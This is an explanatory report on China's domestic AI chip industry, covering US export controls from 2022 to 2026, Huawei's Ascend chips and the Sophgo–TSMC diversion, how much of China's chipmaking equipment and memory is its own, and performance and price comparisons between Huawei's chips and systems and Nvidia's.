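# China's domestic AI chip industry and the power of compute chokepoints

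## How AI chips are made and what the export controls restrict

China's domestic AI chip industry consists of the companies that design, manufacture and package AI processors inside China. The central companies are Huawei, a telecommunications company that also designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. Until a few years ago, Chinese AI developers could buy most of what they needed from abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Since December 2024, it has also restricted the sale of the memory used in those chips. Some allied governments have added restrictions, and China has been building a supply that does not depend on those governments' or the United States' permission.

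Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are packaged processors for AI work. Several steps in making these chips depend on a handful of companies, and one step depends on a single company. Such a step is a compute chokepoint, because its suppliers, or the governments with authority over them, can deny others access to it. Chokepoint power is the ability to change what others do by granting, refusing or setting conditions on that access.

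### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia, an American company that owns no chip factories, dominates the design of AI accelerators. Its engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that carry out the arithmetic. This design software is a chokepoint because most of it comes from three suppliers (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA). Chip design is much less of one, since AMD, Google and Huawei also design accelerators, and part of Nvidia's lead comes from CUDA, the software programmers use to run work on its chips.

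Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC dominates the production of advanced chips, and its nearest Chinese counterpart is SMIC. The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects one layer of the circuit pattern onto it, a step called lithography. A chemical bath washes away part of the film, and etching machines cut the exposed pattern into the material underneath. Other machines deposit thin layers of new material, implant charged atoms, flatten the surface and inspect the result. The foundry repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, which takes months. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the equipment for the steps before and after lithography.

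Lithography is the tightest chokepoint. Older machines print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, which prints finer features in fewer steps. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV machines and also leads the market for DUV machines. A foundry without EUV can still print fine features by exposing the same layer several times with offset patterns, but this is slower, costs more and causes more errors.

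Foundries market each generation of their technology as a process node named in nanometres, but no part of a "3 nm" chip has to measure three nanometres. Transistor density is a better guide to how advanced a process is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the density of TSMC's N3P process at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia is using N3P for its Rubin chips.

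When the layers are complete, the foundry cuts the wafer into dies, each a single piece of silicon. The share of dies that work is called the yield. It depends heavily on die size, because defects are spread roughly evenly across the wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. If a foundry averages one defect for every ten square centimetres, about 67% of its dies would work if each measured 4 square centimetres, but only about 43% would work at 8.5 square centimetres, which is close to the largest size that lithography machines can print. A foundry with a less mature process has a higher D, so increasing the die size reduces its yield by a greater proportion.

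The logic die, which does the computing, can process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. The stacks sit right beside the logic die and connect to it through thousands of tiny wires. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM, with SK Hynix in the lead. This makes memory a second chokepoint, largely outside TSMC's and Nvidia's control.

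In the next step, packaging, technicians mount the logic dies and the memory on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Packaging also lets designers get around the limit on die size. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM in one package, according to Epoch AI. TSMC does much of this work as well. One bad connection can waste all the good silicon in a package, so packaging has its own yield.

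The finished chips go into servers in data centres, where operators link thousands of them together. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Many companies in many countries run data centres, so this step is not a chokepoint in the way that lithography is. But it offers a way around the export controls through remote access, in which a customer uses chips over a network, often in another country, without ever possessing them.

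### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the American controls. Exporters must apply for a licence before shipping a listed item, and they should expect a refusal where the bureau has set a "presumption of denial". The bureau also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. Controls limited to goods made in America would have little reach, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. The bureau therefore relies on "foreign direct product" rules, under which it claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if American technology, software or tools were used to make them.

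The first package of controls, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted both the chips and the means of making them. Officials justified it by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted chips that met two thresholds. A chip had to both exchange data with other chips at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second and score at least 4,800 on the measure that US rules now call total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

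Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, performs roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, giving it a TPP of about 16,000. Analysts often use its rated performance as a unit, the H100-equivalent, to add up the compute of very different chips. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates that the 5.9 million chips Nvidia will ship in 2026 amount to 23 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software, any of which can determine how much work a chip does in practice.

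The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) based its manufacturing controls on what a Chinese factory produces. Exporters needed a licence to supply any factory in China that makes logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below with modern three-dimensional transistors, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while the bureau would judge those for foreign-owned factories case by case. Americans also needed a licence to support such production, even if the equipment was not American.

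The two-number test for chips let a designer keep the arithmetic, slow down the links and stay legal, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800, which it sold to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route in October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of data exchange and added one of "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. From 17 November 2023 the strictest tier covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The density test stops a designer from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each fall below the limit. A chip that just reaches 4,800 on a die of 811 square millimetres, near the largest printable size, has a density of about 5.92.

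Several other changes in that package dealt with evasion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), exporters now needed a licence to sell restricted chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was. The bureau extended the controls to other countries under a US arms embargo and to places through which chips might be diverted, and it restricted more types of chipmaking equipment. It also gave foundries a warning sign that a chip was probably restricted, which was a Chinese customer ordering one with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM.

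By the end of 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security had extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) says that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM and that restricting it would slow China's attempts to make such chips at home. The control covers HBM with a memory bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack, which included every HBM product then in production. It applies only to HBM shipped on its own; HBM packaged with a processor falls under the rules for that processor.

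The same package of 2 December 2024 covered 24 further types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and it added 140 more organisations to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) says the package aims to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses and to impair its development of its own semiconductor industry.

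The December rule also shows how American power over the supply chain comes from US tools. Officials reasoned that these tools are so common in chip factories that any integrated circuit can be presumed to have passed through at least one of them. A foreign chipmaking machine that contains such a circuit can therefore fall under US jurisdiction even if no American company built it. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security largely exempted shipments from a list of partner countries whose governments can control the equipment themselves, including the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington shares power over ASML's machines with the Dutch government.

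The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days, in January 2025. One of them, the foundry due diligence rule, turned the earlier warning sign into a presumption. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a foundry must now treat an advanced logic chip as a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the foundry can show otherwise. The concern was justified, since a teardown that Epoch AI cites found TSMC-made logic dies inside the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025.

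The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, by far the most ambitious of the series, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also proposed to control the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But that same month, after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

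At the end of September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed organisations. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, then suspended that change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

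Policy changed direction again on 31 May 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a reminder that the foreign offices and subsidiaries of Chinese companies have needed licences since November 2023. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant compute to Chinese companies. Its purpose, as stated in the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop remote computing in third countries from defeating the controls on physical shipments. The bureau had asked the public about cloud access as early as October 2023, so this gap in the controls remained for three years after officials first drew attention to it. The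 November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter control, reached "in fits and starts". That seems right, but Washington wavered mostly over who may buy finished chips. It did not lift the restrictions on advanced chipmaking equipment or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which most directly affect what China can make for itself.

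Some researchers and policymakers hope to use these chokepoints to oversee dangerous AI, meaning systems that could cause severe harm, because chips are physical, countable and come from very few suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security took up the idea in its 2023 rule, when it asked industry for chip designs that would work normally in groups of up to, for example, 256 but could not exchange data with chips outside the group fast enough to train the largest models. Such a condition binds only buyers who have no other supplier, and China is building its own supply. How much can China's supply deliver, and does it weaken the power of those who control the existing one?

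## What it means for China to be self-sufficient in AI chips

A country is self-sufficient in AI chips to the extent that it can keep making them after foreign suppliers stop selling. Companies and officials use the word more loosely. When they call a chip Chinese, or a supply chain independent, they may mean any of four things:

- A Chinese company designed the chip, wherever the factory that made it happens to be.
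- A factory in China made the chip, possibly with foreign machines and materials.
- A factory in China made the chip with Chinese machines and materials.
- Chinese factories make enough of these chips to meet the country's demand.

The claims that China can design its own AI chips, make them without imports, and make them in significant numbers need different evidence. A designer needs engineers, software and a foundry willing to make its chips. To operate without imports, a foundry needs a Chinese machine for every step between the bare wafer and the finished die. Even a fully Chinese production line might make too few chips to matter.

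Self-sufficiency is different from parity with Nvidia. A country could make as many mediocre chips as it wanted using only its own resources. Nvidia sells the world's leading AI chips, even though the United States could not currently make them alone.

### The Ascend 910C and the Sophgo dies

Huawei sold the Ascend 910C as a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. The Canadian firm TechInsights took apart several samples and found logic dies made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC'* reports that the memory was HBM2E, an older generation, and came from Samsung and SK Hynix. The most valuable silicon in those samples was therefore foreign, and the main Chinese contribution was the design.

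Huawei could not have ordered the dies openly. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2019, and TSMC stopped supplying it in September 2020, after the US extended its rules to foreign-made chips. According to TechSpot, two people familiar with the case told Reuters that Huawei then gave its designs to another Chinese company, Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC as its own. Sophgo is a chip designer associated with Bitmain, a supplier of bitcoin-mining equipment, according to Verdict. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

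TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after discovering that a die it had supplied matched one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. In January 2025 the US government added Sophgo and 15 related companies to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) includes among its reasons a risk that the companies would divert goods to Huawei.

By then Huawei had most of what it needed. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's order, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. The article also reports that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more under rules that cap fines at twice the value of the transactions. A fine that large would mean the orders were worth at least $500 million.

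*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a similar count of more than 2.9 million dies supplied by TSMC. It also estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two, so the two years of shipments needed roughly 2 million dies, fewer than TSMC had supplied. SMIC was also making Ascend dies over the same period, so some 910Cs probably contain dies made in China, but the model number does not show which ones.

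A stockpile like this delays the effect of a cutoff but does not make its owner self-sufficient. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026. They also believed Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make its data-centre processors and the switches that link its AI chips. If they were right, a Huawei computing system could depend on Taiwan even if SMIC made every AI chip in it.

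### The Ascend 950 and its imported machines

Huawei designs its main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, in China, and according to Epoch AI, SMIC makes the chip's logic dies there too. But SMIC prints those dies on imported DUV machines, and foreign companies supplied much of the other equipment on its production lines.

Most of that trade has been legal. In 2024 Chinese customers bought $38 billion of chipmaking products from the five largest foreign suppliers, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). These customers provided 36% of ASML's revenue and 44% of Tokyo Electron's. In *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the US House Select Committee on the CCP complained that the rules barred only particular Chinese companies from buying advanced DUV machines.

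American officials treat even the design of such chips as partly dependent on US technology. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that advanced chips from Chinese designers, including the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, had probably relied on US software or technology, machines derived from it, or both. Anyone who used the chips without authorisation, anywhere in the world, risked criminal penalties. The bureau had an obvious interest in reading its own powers broadly, but some Chinese analysts agree about the dependence. In *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the industry analyst Ma Jihua names design software and EUV lithography as bottlenecks that China has yet to overcome.

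If foreign companies stopped all sales tomorrow, SMIC would run out of some inputs sooner than others. It would keep its machines, but they need spare parts and servicing. Lam Research had to stop servicing some of its equipment in China after the 2023 restrictions, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura developed replacements for one worn part, the chuck that holds the wafer in place, according to *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (Reuters, in Daily Sabah, 2025). Materials could run short sooner. Japanese companies dominate the supply of advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive film used in lithography. It keeps for only months, so it is much harder to stockpile than machines.

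### How much of the equipment is Chinese

Estimates of China's progress with chipmaking tools depend heavily on whether they count machines or spending. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese machines made up roughly 35% of the tools installed at chip factories, or fabs, in China in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. Chinese tools accounted for about 23% of what Chinese chipmakers spent on new equipment in 2025, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. The share of spending is probably lower because imported machines cost more apiece.

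World market share gives smaller numbers again. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that in 2025 Chinese companies had:

- 12.6% of the world market for polishing tools;
- 10.2% for etching and cleaning tools;
- 9.8% for deposition tools; and
- 0.2% for lithography tools.

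The market research firm Yole Group estimates that Chinese suppliers met over 30% of China's needs in the first three of those categories, and around 12% in ion implantation, resist processing and inspection. The two sets of figures are roughly consistent, because Chinese toolmakers sell mainly at home and China buys more than a third of the world's chipmaking equipment.

Tom's Hardware gives Chinese lithography suppliers around 18% of the domestic market, which is hard to reconcile with their 0.2% share of the world market. The higher figure may include many simple machines, since Yole Group notes that Chinese lithography companies focus on packaging, where the patterns are much coarser. State-affiliated organisations placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth around 850 million yuan, according to Daily Sabah. The average order was about 2 million yuan, or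 less than $300,000, which suggests small-scale buying, since an advanced DUV machine costs tens of millions of dollars. A Chinese manufacturer has since begun low-volume production of more capable DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

Averages across chipmaking steps overstate China's self-sufficiency, because a fab needs every step to work. A fab with Chinese tools for nine out of ten steps would still stop if it couldn't get a tool for the tenth.

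### What the state pays for and requires

The Chinese government was financing its chip industry well before the 2022 export controls. In 2014 it set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. A second fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan. The third, established in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($49 billion), according to Daily Sabah, about as much as the first two combined. That would cover only about fifteen months of China's purchases from the five big foreign toolmakers at the 2024 rate. Local governments, state banks and the chipmakers supply much of the industry's other funding.

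Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that the government issued in May 2015, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and key materials across manufacturing by 2020, and 70% by 2025. Chipmaking tools fell far short of 70% on every measure above. In its October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies, but set no figure for chip output.

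Officials have been telling chipmakers that want approval for new capacity to show that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The government has not published this rule. According to Daily Sabah, authorities typically reject applications that fall short and want fabs to eventually use only Chinese equipment. Some chipmakers are already going beyond the minimum. Wang (2026) reports in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* that the memory maker YMTC plans to buy as much as 70% of the tools for its fourth flash memory factory from Chinese suppliers.

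Officials relax the rule for the advanced production lines that make AI chips, however, because Chinese suppliers cannot yet provide everything those lines need. Strictly requiring 50% there would raise the share of Chinese equipment but could reduce chip output, which Beijing has so far put first. That could change as Chinese tools improve. Naura was testing etching machines on one of SMIC's 7 nm lines at the end of 2025.

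The government also creates demand for the finished chips. According to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), two people told Reuters that new guidance requires data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestically made AI chips. Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and said they would decide on more advanced projects case by case. It was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide. It could affect many projects, since most data centres in China have received some state support, and AI data-centre projects have drawn more than $100 billion in such support since 2021. The article does not explain how regulators define a domestic chip, which matters for a product like the 910C.

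*China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, June 2026) describes a draft plan for a network that would run on 80% Chinese chips, with a target date of 2028. James doubts that China's chip output can support it.

### Designers other than Huawei

China comes closest to self-sufficiency in chip design, apart from the software. Huawei has many domestic competitors, several of which initially used foreign foundries. Biren, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2019, designed its first large AI chip for production at TSMC. Samsung manufactured the first Kunlun chip for the internet company Baidu, whose chip business is now called Kunlunxin.

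Cambricon aims to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. As many as 300,000 of them would be its most advanced models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounts for more than half of its orders. But only about 20% of the largest dies SMIC made for Cambricon met specifications, so the company would have to pay for about five dies to get one that works as intended.

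Alibaba's chip design subsidiary, T-Head, announced the Zhenwu V900 in September 2026 and plans to start mass production in early 2027. T-Head called it the most powerful Chinese AI chip, with roughly three times the performance of its predecessor, the M890. Zhang reports that systems built on the M890 have already supported large models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Chinese AI developers increasingly prepare their models for several of these chips at once. When SenseTime released its SenseNova Loop-9B model in November 2026, more than ten Chinese chipmakers, including Biren, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Huawei, had versions ready the same day, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026). This is a sign of progress on software, but running a finished model is much easier than training a leading one.

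Li (2026) reports in *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips* that some AI developers are going further and designing their own chips, partly because Huawei lacks capacity. A custom design may suit a developer's models better, but it does not add manufacturing capacity. A custom chip made by a Chinese foundry will most likely compete with Huawei's and Cambricon's chips for SMIC's wafers and the same scarce memory.

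### Whether China can make enough

Market share is a poor guide to whether supply meets demand. The research firm Bernstein, whose figures Zhang cites, estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025. It projected that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8% in 2026 and Huawei's would rise to about 50%. Chinese companies could reach 100% simply because foreign chips stopped arriving, even if their customers had less compute than before. A better test is whether Chinese AI developers can buy as many chips as they want at prices they are willing to pay. Many rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which suggests they cannot.

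The government is responding by building more factories. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that China aimed to raise its output of 7 nm and possibly 5 nm-class chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years (the industry normally states such figures per month). According to TrendForce's summary of the report, *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), some sources described a further goal of adding 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. SMIC leads the effort, joined by Hua Hong, a foundry that previously concentrated on older processes, and several chipmakers linked to Huawei.

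The starting point is disputed, so it is unclear how ambitious the target is. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. From the 2025 figure, 100,000 would be roughly a doubling rather than a fivefold increase. Part of the gap between the estimates may come from comparing capacity with actual output, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it. Without figures from SMIC, it is hard to say which estimate is closer.

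SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors on its advanced lines, so not all of those wafers will become AI chips. Other Chinese phone companies, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, have been able to order their processors from TSMC. If TSMC stopped serving them too, they would compete with AI chip designers for SMIC's capacity. China's AI chip output therefore benefits from foreign manufacturing even when the AI chips are made in China.

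Memory is a tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory from the Chinese manufacturers CXMT and XMC will be enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips it expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The table below applies the four meanings of self-sufficiency to each production step, as of December 2026.

| Step | Chinese design | Made in China | Chinese tools and materials | Enough to meet demand |
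|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Yes, from Huawei and many competitors | Yes | Partly; most design software is foreign | Yes |
| Lithography for logic dies | Yes; SMIC runs its own process | Yes, up to 5–7 nm class | Very little; advanced lines rely on imported DUV machines | No |
| Etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing | Yes | Yes | Partly; over 30% of China's needs, according to Yole Group | Partly; imports still fill most of the gap in tools |
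| High-bandwidth memory | Yes, from CXMT and XMC | Yes, in small volumes | Partly; Japanese suppliers still sold key tools in 2025 | No |
| Packaging | Yes | Yes, but behind TSMC's best methods | Partly; Chinese toolmakers lost world market share in 2025 | Unclear |
| Server processors and network chips | Yes | Partly; Huawei probably still used TSMC in 2025 | Very little for advanced chips | Unclear |

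## How Huawei's AI chips and systems compare with Nvidia's

Huawei's best AI chip of 2026 performs about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei tries to compensate by joining many more chips into one machine than Nvidia does. How well that works depends on the links between the chips and on the software, where Nvidia has a long head start.

### The Ascend 950 against the H100 and the B300

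Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950, with the same logic dies but different memory. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that both perform 1 PFLOPS at FP8 and 2 PFLOPS at FP4. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second. FP8 and FP4 are number formats that use 8 and 4 bits per number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them at once.

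At FP8, Nvidia's H100 is about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend. The B300, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, reaches 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4, which is 6.75 times the Ascend's 2 PFLOPS. Epoch AI attributes this gap to differences in die area, transistor density, clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic circuits.

Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, reaches 4 terabytes a second (TB/s), about the same as the H100 and half the B300's 8 TB/s. The 950PR, which went into mass production early in the year, has only 1.6 TB/s. Memory bandwidth has historically improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, so a lag of several years leaves Huawei with a smaller gap in bandwidth than in arithmetic.

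Whether the gap in computing speed or the gap in memory bandwidth matters more depends on the job. When a language model answers a question, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time (decode). For every new token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again. If those weights take up 100 gigabytes, a chip with 4 TB/s of bandwidth can read them at most 40 times a second and a chip with 8 TB/s at most 80 times, no matter how fast either one calculates. The B300's advantage over the 950DT is therefore probably closer to 2 times than to 6.75 times in decode, but it is closer to 6.75 times in prefill.

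Huawei designed its two versions around this difference, selling the 950PR for prefill and for recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see, and the 950DT for decode and training. Epoch AI considers the B300 a fair comparison only for the 950DT. The 950PR is more like Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which is less powerful than the B300 and has the same 2 PFLOPS at FP4 and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth as the 950PR.

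### What a dollar buys

A slower chip can still be a good purchase if it is cheap enough. Epoch AI had no firm price for the 950DT, so it assumed $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar.

Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60%, blaming tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The new price is probably higher than the $32,000 you get by adding 60% to Epoch AI's assumption. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that two people told Reuters Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), up 20% to 50% in two months. Quotes in July, before the increase, must therefore have been roughly $25,000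 to $31,000.

The price of the 950PR has also risen, from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 yuan (about $11,900), according to *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The table shows what each chip offers for its price, using the minimum September prices for Huawei's chips.

| Chip | Price | FP4 arithmetic per dollar (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth per dollar (GB/s) |
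|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI's assumption | $20,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT, September 2026 | $37,255 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Ascend 950PR, September 2026 | $11,900 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

At the September price, the B300 provides 6.3 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, up from 3.4 times, and 1.9 times as much bandwidth per dollar, where the two had been tied. The 950PR is now the better buy of the two Huawei chips on both measures, but it has less memory, so a model may need more chips and more communication between them.

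These ratios show how competitive Huawei would be in an open market, but a Chinese developer cannot buy a B300 directly from Nvidia and may pay much more for a smuggled one. Huawei has raised the price of a far weaker chip almost to Nvidia's level because its customers have few alternatives and its own memory costs have gone up.

### Joining thousands of chips

In his 2025 speech, Xu conceded that mainland China would trail in process nodes for a relatively long time. Huawei's answer is the SuperPoD, a large group of chips linked fast enough to work as one computer, which engineers call a scale-up domain. Nvidia's standard version is the NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips. Each chip in a Blackwell rack can send 0.9 TB/s to the others, and all 72 can do so at once without slowing one another down. Traffic that leaves the rack drops to about a ninth of that speed, so programmers try to keep the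 heaviest communication inside it.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical fibre between them. Each chip can send 0.4 TB/s, and here too all of them can do so at once. Xu puts the system's total performance at up to 300 PFLOPS. The 910C does not support FP8, so that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 1 PFLOPS. On paper, the 384 chips therefore equal about 300 H100s. Huawei had installed more than 300 of the underlying SuperPoDs by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

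The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is much larger. The full version holds 8,192 of the 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, 32 of which contain only communications equipment, and covers 1,000 square metres. Its rated arithmetic is simple to work out:

- 8,192 chips × 2 PFLOPS = 16,384 PFLOPS at FP4.
- 16,384 PFLOPS ÷ 13.5 PFLOPS per B300 = about 1,214 B300s.

That is about 17 NVL72 racks. By memory bandwidth, the SuperPoD equals 4,096 B300s, or 57 racks. At September's prices, its 8,192 Ascend chips would cost more than $300 million, while 1,214 B300s would cost less than $50 million.

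Xu called it the world's most powerful SuperPoD and said it would have 6.7 times the compute of a coming Nvidia system, then known as the NVL144. But the Nvidia system is a single rack of 72 Rubin-generation chips, while Huawei's fills 160 cabinets. Seven Nvidia racks would provide the same rated compute, although the links between racks would be slower than those inside them. Google also builds at this scale, connecting 9,216 of its own AI chips in one system.

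### Why the SuperPoD delivers less than its rated compute

The figure of 1,214 B300s assumes that every chip is always busy. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips, and the wait tends to grow with the size of the system.

Huawei cannot connect 8,192 chips with the kind of network it used for 384. According to Epoch AI, the SuperPoD connects 64 chips within a rack, then 16 racks into a pod of 1,024 chips, and then eight pods through another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a chip in another pod passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Each chip can send about 1 TB/s into the network, but the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of a system can exchange data with the other half, is a better measure, but Huawei has not published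 it.

The congestion does little harm if programmers can keep most traffic local. One promising case is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many specialised parts and uses only a few for each token. Operators can spread the parts over hundreds of chips, so each chip stores and runs fewer of them. The messages between chips are frequent but very small, so the bandwidth of each link matters less. Other work, including much of training, requires the chips to exchange large amounts of data, which reduces the advantage of a huge domain.

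Optical links also use a lot of power. Huawei's next SuperPoD, with 4,096 chips, uses 5,500 optical units of a new type in place of at least 40,000 conventional ones, which TechNode reports saves more than 550 kilowatts. That is more than 130 watts per AI chip, so the conventional units would have used even more than that to move data. Nvidia avoids most of this power use by using copper links inside its racks.

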